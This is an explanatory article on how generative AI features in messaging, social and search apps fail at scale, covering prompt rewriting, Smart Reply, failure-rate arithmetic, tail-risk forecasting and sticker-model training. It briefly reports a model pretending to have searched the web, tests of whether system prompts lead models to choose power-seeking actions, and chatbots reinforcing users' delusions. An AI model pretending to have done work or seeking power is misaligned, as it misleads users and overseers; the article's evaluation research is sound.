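# Failures of generative AI features in mass-market messaging, social and search apps

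## What a generative feature inside an app is

A generative feature is a function inside an existing app that uses an AI model to produce new text, images or audio. Since 2023, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and other companies behind the largest messaging, social and search apps have added such features to products people already used for other purposes. Someone who opens WhatsApp to write to a sister, or Google to look up a bus timetable, now finds an AI model in the same window. These features usually work as planned, but sometimes they produce output that neither the company nor the user wanted, even though the underlying model did well on its tests.

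The features come in a few kinds. Sticker and image makers, such as the one Meta built into its messaging apps, turn a typed word or phrase into a picture. Built-in chatbots appear in the user's list of conversations, as Snapchat's My AI does alongside friends. Automatic summaries condense web pages, messages or notifications, usually without the user asking. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above search results, are the biggest example. Suggested replies offer a ready-made answer to a message. Photo tools alter an existing picture, often of real people. Sticker makers in particular are short-prompt features, which means they work from one or a few words, with no conversation to show what the user means.

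In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May and that AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, had more than 1 billion. By then, people had made over 50 billion images with the company's Nano Banana image models. Meta (2026) told investors in July that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day, including 2 billion on Instagram, and Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, gave an average of 3.64 billion for the following quarter. Not all of those people use the AI in the apps. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta AI, the assistant that people reach mainly through WhatsApp, had more than a billion monthly users, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. In July 2026 he added that daily use had risen 60%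 since the company rebuilt the assistant. Snap counts 977 million monthly users of its app, according to 星島日報's *Q3營收不及預期 Snap股後重挫* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report on its results.

People have to install a stand-alone chatbot or visit its page to use it. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users this way by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). AI Overviews had two and a half times as many in May without anybody installing anything. Pichai did not explain what counts as using an Overview, which appears whether or not the searcher wants one. Some searchers don't want them, including a PC Gamer writer who describes using a browser extension to hide them in *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Pichai says people who use the AI features search more, which may well be true but doesn't show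 how many would have switched the features on.

The existing audience also includes children. Veiga reports that in August 2026 Meta settled with 48 US states for $18 billion over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta also agreed to take steps to keep under-13s off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts. The case was about social media in general, but generative features inside those apps have the same users.

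People also type less into an app than into a chatbot. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, Pichai said in October, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A prompt for a sticker maker may be a single noun. Users can then send the output to other people with one tap. WhatsApp carried 30 million messages a second at its peak during the 2026 World Cup final, by Meta's count.

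### The path of a request

Suppose a twelve-year-old in a class group chat follows the usual steps to make a sticker, opening the sticker maker and typing "beach day".

Those two words are an underspecified prompt because they leave the system to fill in details such as who is on the beach, how old they are and what they are wearing. A model can score well on prompts of a sentence or two, where the writer has specified such details, and still have little information to work with here.

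Before the user's request reaches a model, the app adds context, which may include the phone's language, the country, earlier messages in the chat, or a photo the user has picked. Developers decide how much to send, and privacy is a good reason to send little. But if the app leaves out a child's age, even a model that reliably draws child-safe pictures for accounts marked as children's will treat the account as an adult's. Earlier messages sent with the request, such as a classmate's joke, can also affect the response.

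Along with the context, the developer sends the model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that accompany every request. For stickers, these might ask for bright cartoon figures with cheerful faces. The developer wrote the instructions once, with typical requests in mind, such as a day at the beach, but they also apply when someone types "hospice", where a cheerful cartoon is less suitable.

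Many features then automatically expand or change the user's request before it reaches the model that answers it, often using a second language model. This is called prompt rewriting. "Beach day" might become "smiling young woman in a bikini on a sunny beach, cartoon style", and the image model draws that. A tester who checked only the image model would find no fault, because the picture matches the prompt. The child never sees the longer prompt and gets a picture that nobody in the class group asked for.

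Image and text models usually pick each output at random from a range of likely ones, so repeating a prompt gives a different picture, and a test run covers only some of that range. A failure rate (the share of uses that produce a defined kind of bad output) can be too low to show up in testing and still result in many bad stickers in an app of this size. The app may also run a smaller, faster version of the model than the one the company published scores for.

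An app normally passes the model's output through an output filter, a program that checks it and decides whether the user may see it. Developers often pair the filter with a blocklist, a list of words that cause a system to refuse a request or withhold an output. Both tools judge each item largely on its own. The filter passes the beach sticker because it detects no nudity, and it has no information about the class group. A blocklist that contains "shoot" will stop some threats, but it will also stop a photographer planning a job.

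A model's test scores don't show where an app will put its output, and the placement matters. A generated sticker that might be fine between two adults on holiday could be unsuitable when it appears next to the send button in a chat with thirty children. A summary above the search results looks like the search engine's own answer, while the same sentences in a chatbot window look like the chatbot's.

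To catch such faults, a company has to test the assembled feature. One way is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, before or after release. Another is a staged release, in which the company gives the feature to a small share of users first and widens access in steps. If problems still appear, the company can order a rollback, which returns the feature to an earlier version or switches it off.

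### Smart Reply, an early case

Google ran into several of these problems in 2015 with Smart Reply, a feature in its Inbox email app. Smart Reply offered three short answers, each no longer than a line, under an incoming email, and the user could send one with a tap or two. Engineers trained a neural network on 238 million messages, 153 million of which had no reply. Given an incoming message *o*, the system was meant to find the reply *r* with the highest probability *P*(*r* | *o*), that is, the reply a person would most likely have sent.

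The prototype suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) attributes this to the training goal and describes the system as "doing exactly what we'd trained it to do". "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common replies, so they were safe guesses when the incoming message gave the network little information.

They fixed it by adjusting each candidate's score for how common the reply is in general. In a made-up example, "I love you" has a 3% chance of following a particular email and a 4% chance of following any email, while "Tuesday works" has a 2% chance here and a 0.1% chance in general. "I love you" wins on raw probability, but dividing the specific chance by the general one gives it a score of 0.75, against 20 for "Tuesday works". Google's correction was gentler than this full division, which would favour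 odd replies just for being rare. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) call it "light normalization" in *Smart Reply*, the engineers' paper on the finished system. In their example, the all-purpose "Yes!" dropped out of the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?"

Missing context made the fault worse. The Awl's *Love Communicated* points out that the model had no information about how sender and receiver were related, so it suggested the same replies to a boss and a long-lost sibling. The article also quotes an explanation from Google's side, that the staff who tested the feature often wrote "I love you" to one another. This fits the statistical account, since either way the phrase was common in the data. Early versions also proposed another common phrase, "Sent from my iPhone", as a reply, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

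The score adjustment dealt with replies that were too general but not with rude ones, which are common in the real email the network had learned from. Kannan and colleagues list replies they did not want to show, such as "thanks hon!", "Leave me alone" and "your the best!". They judged that limiting the network's vocabulary would catch swearing and spelling mistakes but not the many ways of being offensive in ordinary words, so they drew up a list of replies the system was allowed to suggest.

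The team took the few million most frequent sentences in the email data, with identities removed, and grouped them by intent. They started with about 100 hand-made groups of three to five examples each. An algorithm then extended the labels to similar sentences and proposed new groups, and human raters checked whether the leading members of each group belonged there. From then on, the network could only rank replies on the list, not compose its own. "I love you" was one of the hand-made groups, so the engineers had evidently kept the phrase as a possible reply while stopping the network from choosing it by default.

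A separate network, which needed less computation, also blocked suggestions for about 89% of messages, including those on sensitive topics or with open-ended questions. The three suggestions also had to differ in intent. If at least one of the top two was a clear yes and none of the three was a no, the system replaced the third with a refusal, because the network that generated replies was heavily biased towards agreement. When the team turned off the variety rules, clicks fell by about 7.5%.

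This design worked well enough for Smart Reply to assist with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, and *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) still describes the same sequence of trigger, fixed list and variety check. Most later features cannot copy it, because nobody can list every acceptable sticker or web page summary the way they can list short email replies. The developers of sticker and summary features therefore let the model compose freely and check its output afterwards.

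Google was also lucky that the fault was common, because one that appeared once in a million emails would probably have reached the public. The engineers could see only aggregate statistics, not users' emails, which they said made debugging harder. But the feature suggested "I love you" so often that employees noticed it at work, and their feedback got it fixed before launch, according to *Computer, respond to this email*, the product announcement that accompanied Google's research post.

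### What counts as an alignment failure

An alignment failure is behaviour in ordinary use that departs from what the developer intended or from what users and affected people can reasonably accept. Suggesting "I love you" as a reply to a user's manager is a mild example. Limiting the definition to ordinary use excludes deliberate misuse, where the tool produces the harm its user intended, as when a pupil uses a photo editor to make a humiliating picture of a classmate. A plain factual error is also different, because everyone agrees on what the system should have done. For example, a chatbot asked for the African countries that begin with K might leave out Kenya.

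*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, makes similar distinctions. It defines "failure modes" as recurring breakdowns that involve both the technology and the people around it, and lists hallucination (confident invention), malicious use and failure of safety guardrails separately. It also groups failures by whether they originate in design, in development and evaluation, in release, or in use. These categories can overlap. After eight experts checked the team's 24 short scenarios illustrating 12 failure modes, the team moved two scenarios to a different category and marked four more as plausible examples of a further failure mode. In the survey that followed, 960 people in the United States were widely aware of failures they could see in an output, but often unaware of those that began with a developer's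 choices about design or release. This is roughly what one would expect if users see the sticker but never the rewritten prompt.

Not everyone would call these failures "alignment" problems. To many people the word suggests a system that pursues goals of its own, and Smart Reply had none. On this view, a bad sticker is a product defect or unsuitable content that got past the moderators. Kannan and colleagues classed their problems as matters of "response quality" and "utility". Li and colleagues, too, complain that studies of how the public sees AI risk often overlook "basic failures of functionality". The objection has some force, because in many incidents the fault lies in the context or the filter rather than in the model.

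People who call this kind of failure an alignment problem mean that the system was built to produce something other than what people wanted from it. The Smart Reply prototype is close to a textbook case, because Google wanted useful replies but trained it to produce likely ones. Whether a failure is treated as an alignment problem or a moderation problem also affects the fix. A moderation team would have put "I love you" on a blocklist, but the prototype would have kept answering everything with "Thanks".

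## How failure rates, number of uses and size of tests are related

A fault that turns up once in a million uses is much harder to catch than Smart Reply's "I love you" suggestions. Testers will probably never see it, but a feature with a billion uses a day will produce it about 1,000 times a day.

### The basic arithmetic

If people use a feature *N* times a day and each use fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *Np* a day. The same calculation works for totals. Google's Nano Banana models have generated 50 billion images, so a failure rate of one in a million would mean 50,000 failures.

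Each test has the same probability *p* of failing as a real use, but there are far fewer tests than uses. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one reveals the fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A company that runs 10,000 tests on a feature that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the fault. If the tests miss it and the feature is then used a billion times a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day.

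A run of *n* tests without a failure puts an upper limit on the failure rate, *p*. The usual limit is the highest rate that would still give such a run 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the feature fails less than once in about 3,300 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures a day if the feature is used a billion times a day.

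| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests reveal it | Clean tests needed to support a lower rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 100 |

Measuring a failure rate takes even more tests than ruling out a high one. The standard error of a rate *p* measured over *n* tests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million tests. Real users can supply that many in a day. If a company releases a feature that would get a billion uses a day to 1% of its users first, they will use it about 10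 million times on the first day. A one-in-a-million fault will happen about ten times in those uses, though somebody still has to notice it.

### Why failures cluster

These formulas treat every use as equally likely to fail, but some prompts are much more likely to fail than others. If *fᵢ* is the share of uses in which people enter prompt *i*, and *qᵢ* is the chance that this prompt produces a bad output, the overall failure rate is *p* = Σ *fᵢqᵢ*, summed over all prompts.

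Suppose a hypothetical sticker generator works perfectly except when someone types "hospice", which happens once in 200,000 uses and produces an unacceptable sticker half the time. The overall failure rate is 1 in 400,000. At a billion uses a day, that is 2,500 unacceptable stickers a day, all going to people who typed "hospice". A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 5% chance of containing the word. A tester who thought to try the word and typed it four times would have a 94% chance of seeing the fault.

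Random sampling of traffic still gives a fair estimate of the average rate, but it provides very little information about any one rare prompt. A fixed list of prompts has a worse problem, because the 3/*n* limit applies only to the prompts on the list. A company that runs 100 prompts 100 times each gets 10,000 outputs, but "hospice" may not be among those 100 prompts. The frequencies also change. When a news story leads thousands of people to type the same word on one day, *fᵢ* jumps and the failures occur close together, even though the model hasn't changed.

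Kim and colleagues found that failures clustered strongly in school arithmetic problems, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem and gave them to three small models. In one problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from versions where one number was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. The team reported only combinations of model and problem that produced enough failures to study, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. But the clustering became sharper when they removed random slips by taking a majority vote over many answers.

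Small changes in wording can affect the chance of a harmful answer as much as changes of subject, and people typing into an app can't know which wording is riskier. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the system. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to about one in five with the worst rewording.

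The same prompt can produce different outputs, so one acceptable output is weak evidence that later ones will be acceptable. Angell and colleagues also put 313 harmful requests to five models and compared one answer per request with 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. These were deliberate requests for harmful material, not ordinary use, and the models were small.

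Testers can deal with clustering by trying sensitive prompts far more often than users do, then weighting the results by how often users enter them. In the sticker example, they would try "hospice" 100 times, find that about half the results are bad, and multiply that rate by the prompt's frequency of 1 in 200,000. Kim and colleagues automated the search for failure-prone inputs and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling. OpenAI's similar method, LASER, uses simple classifiers to pick out the conversations most useful for safety evaluation. All of these methods depend on having some idea where the failures are, and an automated search has nothing to guide it if no early test includes a prompt like "hospice".

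### Weighting by severity

A single failure rate also mixes trivial faults with serious ones. Suppose one sticker in 10,000 shows a hand with six fingers and one in 10 million shows a child in a sexual pose. At a billion uses a day, that means 100,000 stickers with six-fingered hands and 100 that sexualise a child. Engineers who set priorities by count alone would spend nearly all their time on the trivial fault.

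Weighting each kind of failure by a severity *sᵢ* turns the daily total into *N* Σ *fᵢqᵢsᵢ*. If the company treats the second fault as 10,000 times worse than the first, the second accounts for ten times as much of the weighted harm. But no data can establish that ratio, and many people would reject any ratio between the two. A company can avoid choosing one by setting a separate limit for each kind of failure. It then needs about 30 million tests with no failure of the worst kind to support a limit of one in 10 million for that kind.

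Researchers have been looking for ways to measure such rare, severe outputs with fewer tests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an output is at least as bad as a given level by working up to that level in stages. If one output in ten is mildly bad, one in ten of those is worse, and so on for four steps, the final level has a probability of 1 in 10,000, although no step required finding anything rarer than one in ten. The method needed as few as 200 tests of a model. So far the researchers have applied it to outputs that run on too long or repeat themselves, which a program can score. To use it on stickers, a company would need an equally reliable score for how offensive or frightening a sticker is.

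### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large-scale use from tests in which none had appeared. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started from each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single output shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts can both pass a test even if one fails once in 100 tries and the other once in 10 million, so they measured this probability to see how likely each prompt is to fail.

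They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. In a made-up example, the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least about 1 in 60.

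Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts this regular shrinking for one common type of distribution. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). For the riskiest prompts, this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it.

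The researchers used the forecast to calculate the highest risk to expect from any single prompt, the share of prompts above a chosen risk, and the chance that at least one of *n* prompts produces the behaviour. That chance is 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability that prompt *i* produces the behaviour and the product runs over all the prompts. This is the formula for *n* tests with a separate probability for each prompt. The chance can be high even when every prompt is fairly safe.

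In the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the risk from the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when the team used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was about fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

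In a second set of experiments, closer to ordinary apps, the team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine and used multiple-choice questions to test whether any led a model to choose actions such as seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers write a system prompt for every generative feature, so a method like this could in principle flag a risky prompt before launch. However, the team warns that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

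Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test set, but an app of the size discussed here would need a millionfold forecast, from 1,000 prompts to a billion. They expect the trend to continue that far but have not checked. They also assumed that test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, so the forecast could be wrong if a holiday or a new craze changes what people ask. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of all harmful answers.

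Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which produces such answers more often, and then corrected for the difference. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's internals. They also used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to AI agents and trains them so that a few new tasks give a better forecast of the worst case.

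### Tests built from real traffic

A company that already has millions of users can test a new model on their real conversations instead of guessing what they will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The team takes recent conversations with identifying details removed, deletes the old model's last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model grades the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team grades real answers in the same way and compares the rates with those from the test.

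In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI tested forecasts from replayed traffic on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts were right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13.

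Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for cases in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and much less to changes in what people asked. A test that uses real prompts can therefore still give inaccurate forecasts if the rest of the feature differs from the one users get.

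Replaying traffic also cannot reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate that would produce 5,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. New kinds of failure have to be even more common to be detected. If a failure never occurred in about 700,000 real conversations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 233,000 for its rate. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit needs ten examples to recognise an unfamiliar problem, and they allowed for up to ten such problems at once, which raised the detection threshold to about 1 in 35,000.

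The sample leaves out people who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and all conversations with attached files. A sample for testing a photo tool would need to include attachments. Outside auditors have less data, but Williams and colleagues got useful results from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

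### ChatGPT users in distress

Companies seldom publish figures on rare failures, so OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) attracted a lot of attention when it appeared in October. ChatGPT is a stand-alone chatbot, but the same questions apply to features inside apps. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so these rates came to about 1.2 million people and just under 600,000, as Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) reported.

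These figures count people in a certain state, not bad answers, and ChatGPT may have answered most of these people well. The figures also grow as the service gains users. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same shares, that would be at least 1.35 million and 630,000 people, even if the chatbot and its users behaved as before.

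A rate also depends on whether it counts users, messages or conversations. OpenAI gave separate figures for messages: 0.05% contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained signs of psychosis or mania. These are lower than the figures for users because someone who writes one such message may write a hundred others that week. A German news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, changed the 0.15% of users to 0.15% of conversations, and 1.2 million people to 1.2 million conversations.

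OpenAI said much less about how often its answers were bad. It estimated that an update had made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common, but did not give the rate before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. The 9% failure rate in the test therefore cannot be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate the number of bad answers a week.

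Williams and colleagues later measured how often bad answers occur in use. For GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they found that 3.7 of every 100,000 answers gave unsafe help on self-harm or suicide, 5.2 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 32.1 encouraged unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. At a billion answers a day, the first rate would mean 37,000 unsafe answers a day. Dividing that rate by the October share of messages with suicidal signs would not give the chance that a person in danger gets a bad answer, because the two figures are based on different models, categories and samples.

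Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of messages with such signs and 99% of those without. In a million messages, it would flag 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. Counting every flag as a real case would give a rate about 100 times too high. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Even clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

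Anthropic researchers assessed the user's state separately from the chatbot's behaviour in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about 1 in 300 conversations, and a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Problems were concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm also got more thumbs-up than average, so user ratings would have been a poor way for a company to find bad answers.

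### Whether raw counts mislead

People often object to figures like the 1.2 million on the grounds that any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many cases of any problem. OpenAI made this point in its disclosure, writing that mental health symptoms and distress are "universally present in human societies". The company called the cases extremely rare, but critics replied that they still amounted to hundreds of thousands of people (Health Tech World, *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms*, 2025).

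The number of distressed users is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT causes distress, as OpenAI says. Finding out would require comparing users with similar people who do not use it. But the critics are right that the number should affect how carefully the company tests, since more than a million people a week may be asking ChatGPT for help at a dangerous moment.

The objection is weaker for bad answers, because the company can change how often they occur. An app's size also affects which fixes are worth making. A fix that eliminates one failure per million uses prevents one failure a day in an app with a million daily uses and 1,000 a day in an app with a billion, and the engineering may cost about the same. It can therefore be careless to accept a failure rate in a large product that would be reasonable in a small one.

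Raw counts mislead when people use them to rank companies. If one sticker maker produces 20,000 bad stickers a day from a billion uses and another produces 2,000 from 50 million, the first has ten times as many failures but half the failure rate. Rates are comparable only if both companies count the same things as failures, use the same kind of grader and divide by the same unit, such as uses, messages or people. Google's stated rate for AI Overviews needs the same checks. Rates from small samples also need a margin of error. Ten failures in a million tests are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per million.

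The mix of prompts has to match too. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with both the prompts and the model, so a failure rate describes a model on a particular set of prompts. If the second sticker maker is popular with teenagers who type in their classmates' names, it receives harder prompts than one that mostly makes birthday greetings. Running both on the same prompts would show which is better built. Weighting the results by what each company's users type and how severe each failure is would show which does more harm.

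The last comparison is with what people would have used otherwise. For an AI summary, that is the ordinary list of search results, which also contains errors. For a sticker maker, it is a fixed set of drawn stickers, and one person can look through all of them before release.

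## What image and sticker features produce from one-word prompts

An AI sticker generator draws a new nurse every time someone types "nurse", whereas an illustrator drawing a fixed set of stickers decides once what the nurse looks like. Like "beach day", the prompt "nurse" leaves out most of the details, so a huge number of pictures would be acceptable. The generator fills in those details from associations it learned in training, largely from pictures and captions that people put online.

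Let *w* be the typed word, *a* one possible combination of missing details, and *x* a finished picture. The chance of getting that picture is *P*(*x* | *w*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *w*) *P*(*x* | *a*, *w*), summed over all combinations of details. The prompt "a male nurse in his fifties, in blue scrubs, on a night ward" fixes most of *a*, so the result depends mainly on how well the model draws. If the user types only "nurse", the model fills in nearly all the details from *P*(*a* | *w*), the association it has learned between the word and those details.

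Sticker generators have produced some associations that only become visible over many pictures and others that are objectionable in a single one. Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, a report published when the company launched its first generative features in September 2023, gives an example of the first kind, a model that draws only women when someone asks for a nurse. If a model draws women 80% of the time and returns four stickers per request, about 41% of users will see four women, and few of them will find that odd. An example of the second kind is a weapon in the hands of a child whom the user described only by nationality.

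### Inside a text-to-sticker model

Meta first offered AI stickers to a limited group of English-language users. According to Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), the tool used technology from Llama 2, then the company's language model, and its image model, Emu. *Text-to-Sticker* (Sinha, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail a similar system that Meta researchers built from Emu, but does not identify it as the one in the apps, and the shipped version may differ.

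A request in their system first goes through an optional "prompt enhancer", a language model with 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The developers give it several examples of reworded prompts, and it generates a new one from whatever the user typed. They built it because people type simple, abstract things such as "love", which in their example becomes "a wide-eyed puppy holding a heart".

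The longer prompt then goes to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text, until a 256-by-256-pixel image remains. A final component makes the background transparent so that the sticker doesn't have to be a rectangle.

The enhancer adds details to every short prompt it receives. Sinha and colleagues say these details don't change the prompt's meaning, which is reasonable for "love", where the enhancer added a puppy the user hadn't mentioned. But for "Palestinian boy", it could add an object in the boy's hands, and that could change the meaning.

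Before further training, Emu could already make stickers if the developers added style words to the prompt, but the results were repetitive and often left out parts of the prompt. In the paper's appendix, a request for a boy with a panda produces no boy, and a request for a leopard next to a wolf produces a leopard with a wolf's head. The developers therefore trained Emu further in stages.

The researchers first collected 21 million image-text pairs through hashtags such as #stickers, #cutestickers and #cartoon. They removed pairs with low automatic scores for how well the text matched the image, and images in which writing covered 8% or more of the area. They describe no filter for stereotyped or offensive content at this stage, although drawings posted under #cartoon may well include caricatures.

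The team then wrote prompts by pairing 36 common emotions with 8 words for people (such as "teen" and "girl"), 22 occupations and 83 animals, which gave phrases like "an angry hippo". They did the same with actions, some for one subject and some for two, as in "a turtle giving present to a rabbit". A language model wrote further prompts for landscapes and activities. Human raters looked at five or six stickers per prompt and passed or failed each one on visual quality and on match with the prompt. Only 20% of the stickers showing human emotions passed, compared with 38% of those showing animal emotions. The team used about 14,700 approved stickers for training.

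The researchers' examples of words for people refer to age, sex or job, and none refers to nationality or religion. If the full lists were similar, the raters had few chances to correct what the model drew for "Palestinian" or "Jew", and its associations with those words came from the earlier training.

For the house style, designers picked 4,235 more stickers by hand. Training on their choices improved the style but undid some of the gains in accuracy. In the final method, Style Tailoring, the model learns the first 100 of 1,000 noise-removal steps from the rater-approved stickers and the other 900 from the designers' choices. This works because the early steps determine what is in the picture and the later ones how it looks.

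| Stage of training | Stickers that match the prompt | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Emu with added style words | 76% | 0.469 |
| After the 21 million hashtag pairs | 82.4% | 0.696 |
| Then the rater-approved stickers | 91.1% | 0.570 |
| Then the designers' choices | 85.3% | 0.466 |
| Both sets together (Style Tailoring) | 88.3% | 0.541 |

The diversity score measures how different two stickers from the same prompt look. It rose sharply with the hashtag data, then fell each time people selected stickers for the model to imitate. Such selection can also unintentionally strengthen a stereotype. In a hypothetical example, a model draws male doctors 80% of the time, and raters approve 40% of the men but only 20% of the women, perhaps because the men better match their idea of a doctor. Men then make up 89% of the doctors in the next training set. The researchers did not measure whether their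 selection process strengthened stereotypes.

### What the developers measured

Sinha and colleagues judged visual quality using 750 prompts covering daily activities, aspirational phrases and combinations of objects, with two stickers per prompt. Raters checked nine features, including colour, sharpness, centring and human faces. The team judged prompt alignment, meaning whether the sticker shows what the prompt describes, using 300 deliberately hard prompts with ten stickers each. Of these prompts, 100 were about emotions and 200 about actions and interactions. Three raters checked the subject, number of subjects, face and emotion, action and body parts, and the majority decided. The team scored style and diversity automatically, using about 4,150 reference stickers for style.

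Neither the paper nor its appendix contains a safety or bias test. In the alignment checks, raters looked for things that were missing or wrong, but had no category for things the prompt hadn't requested. A well-drawn image of a boy with a rifle could therefore pass every visual and alignment check for the prompt "boy".

Raters found the stickers more varied with the prompt enhancer in 67% of comparisons, more varied without it in 19%, and equally varied in the rest. Prompt alignment did not change, but the prompts used to test it already name a subject and an emotion or action, so the enhancer has less to add to them than to a one-word prompt like "love".

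The diversity score is similarly limited because it compares the stickers' appearance rather than their meaning. Ten stickers of the same stereotype in different colours and poses would count as diverse.

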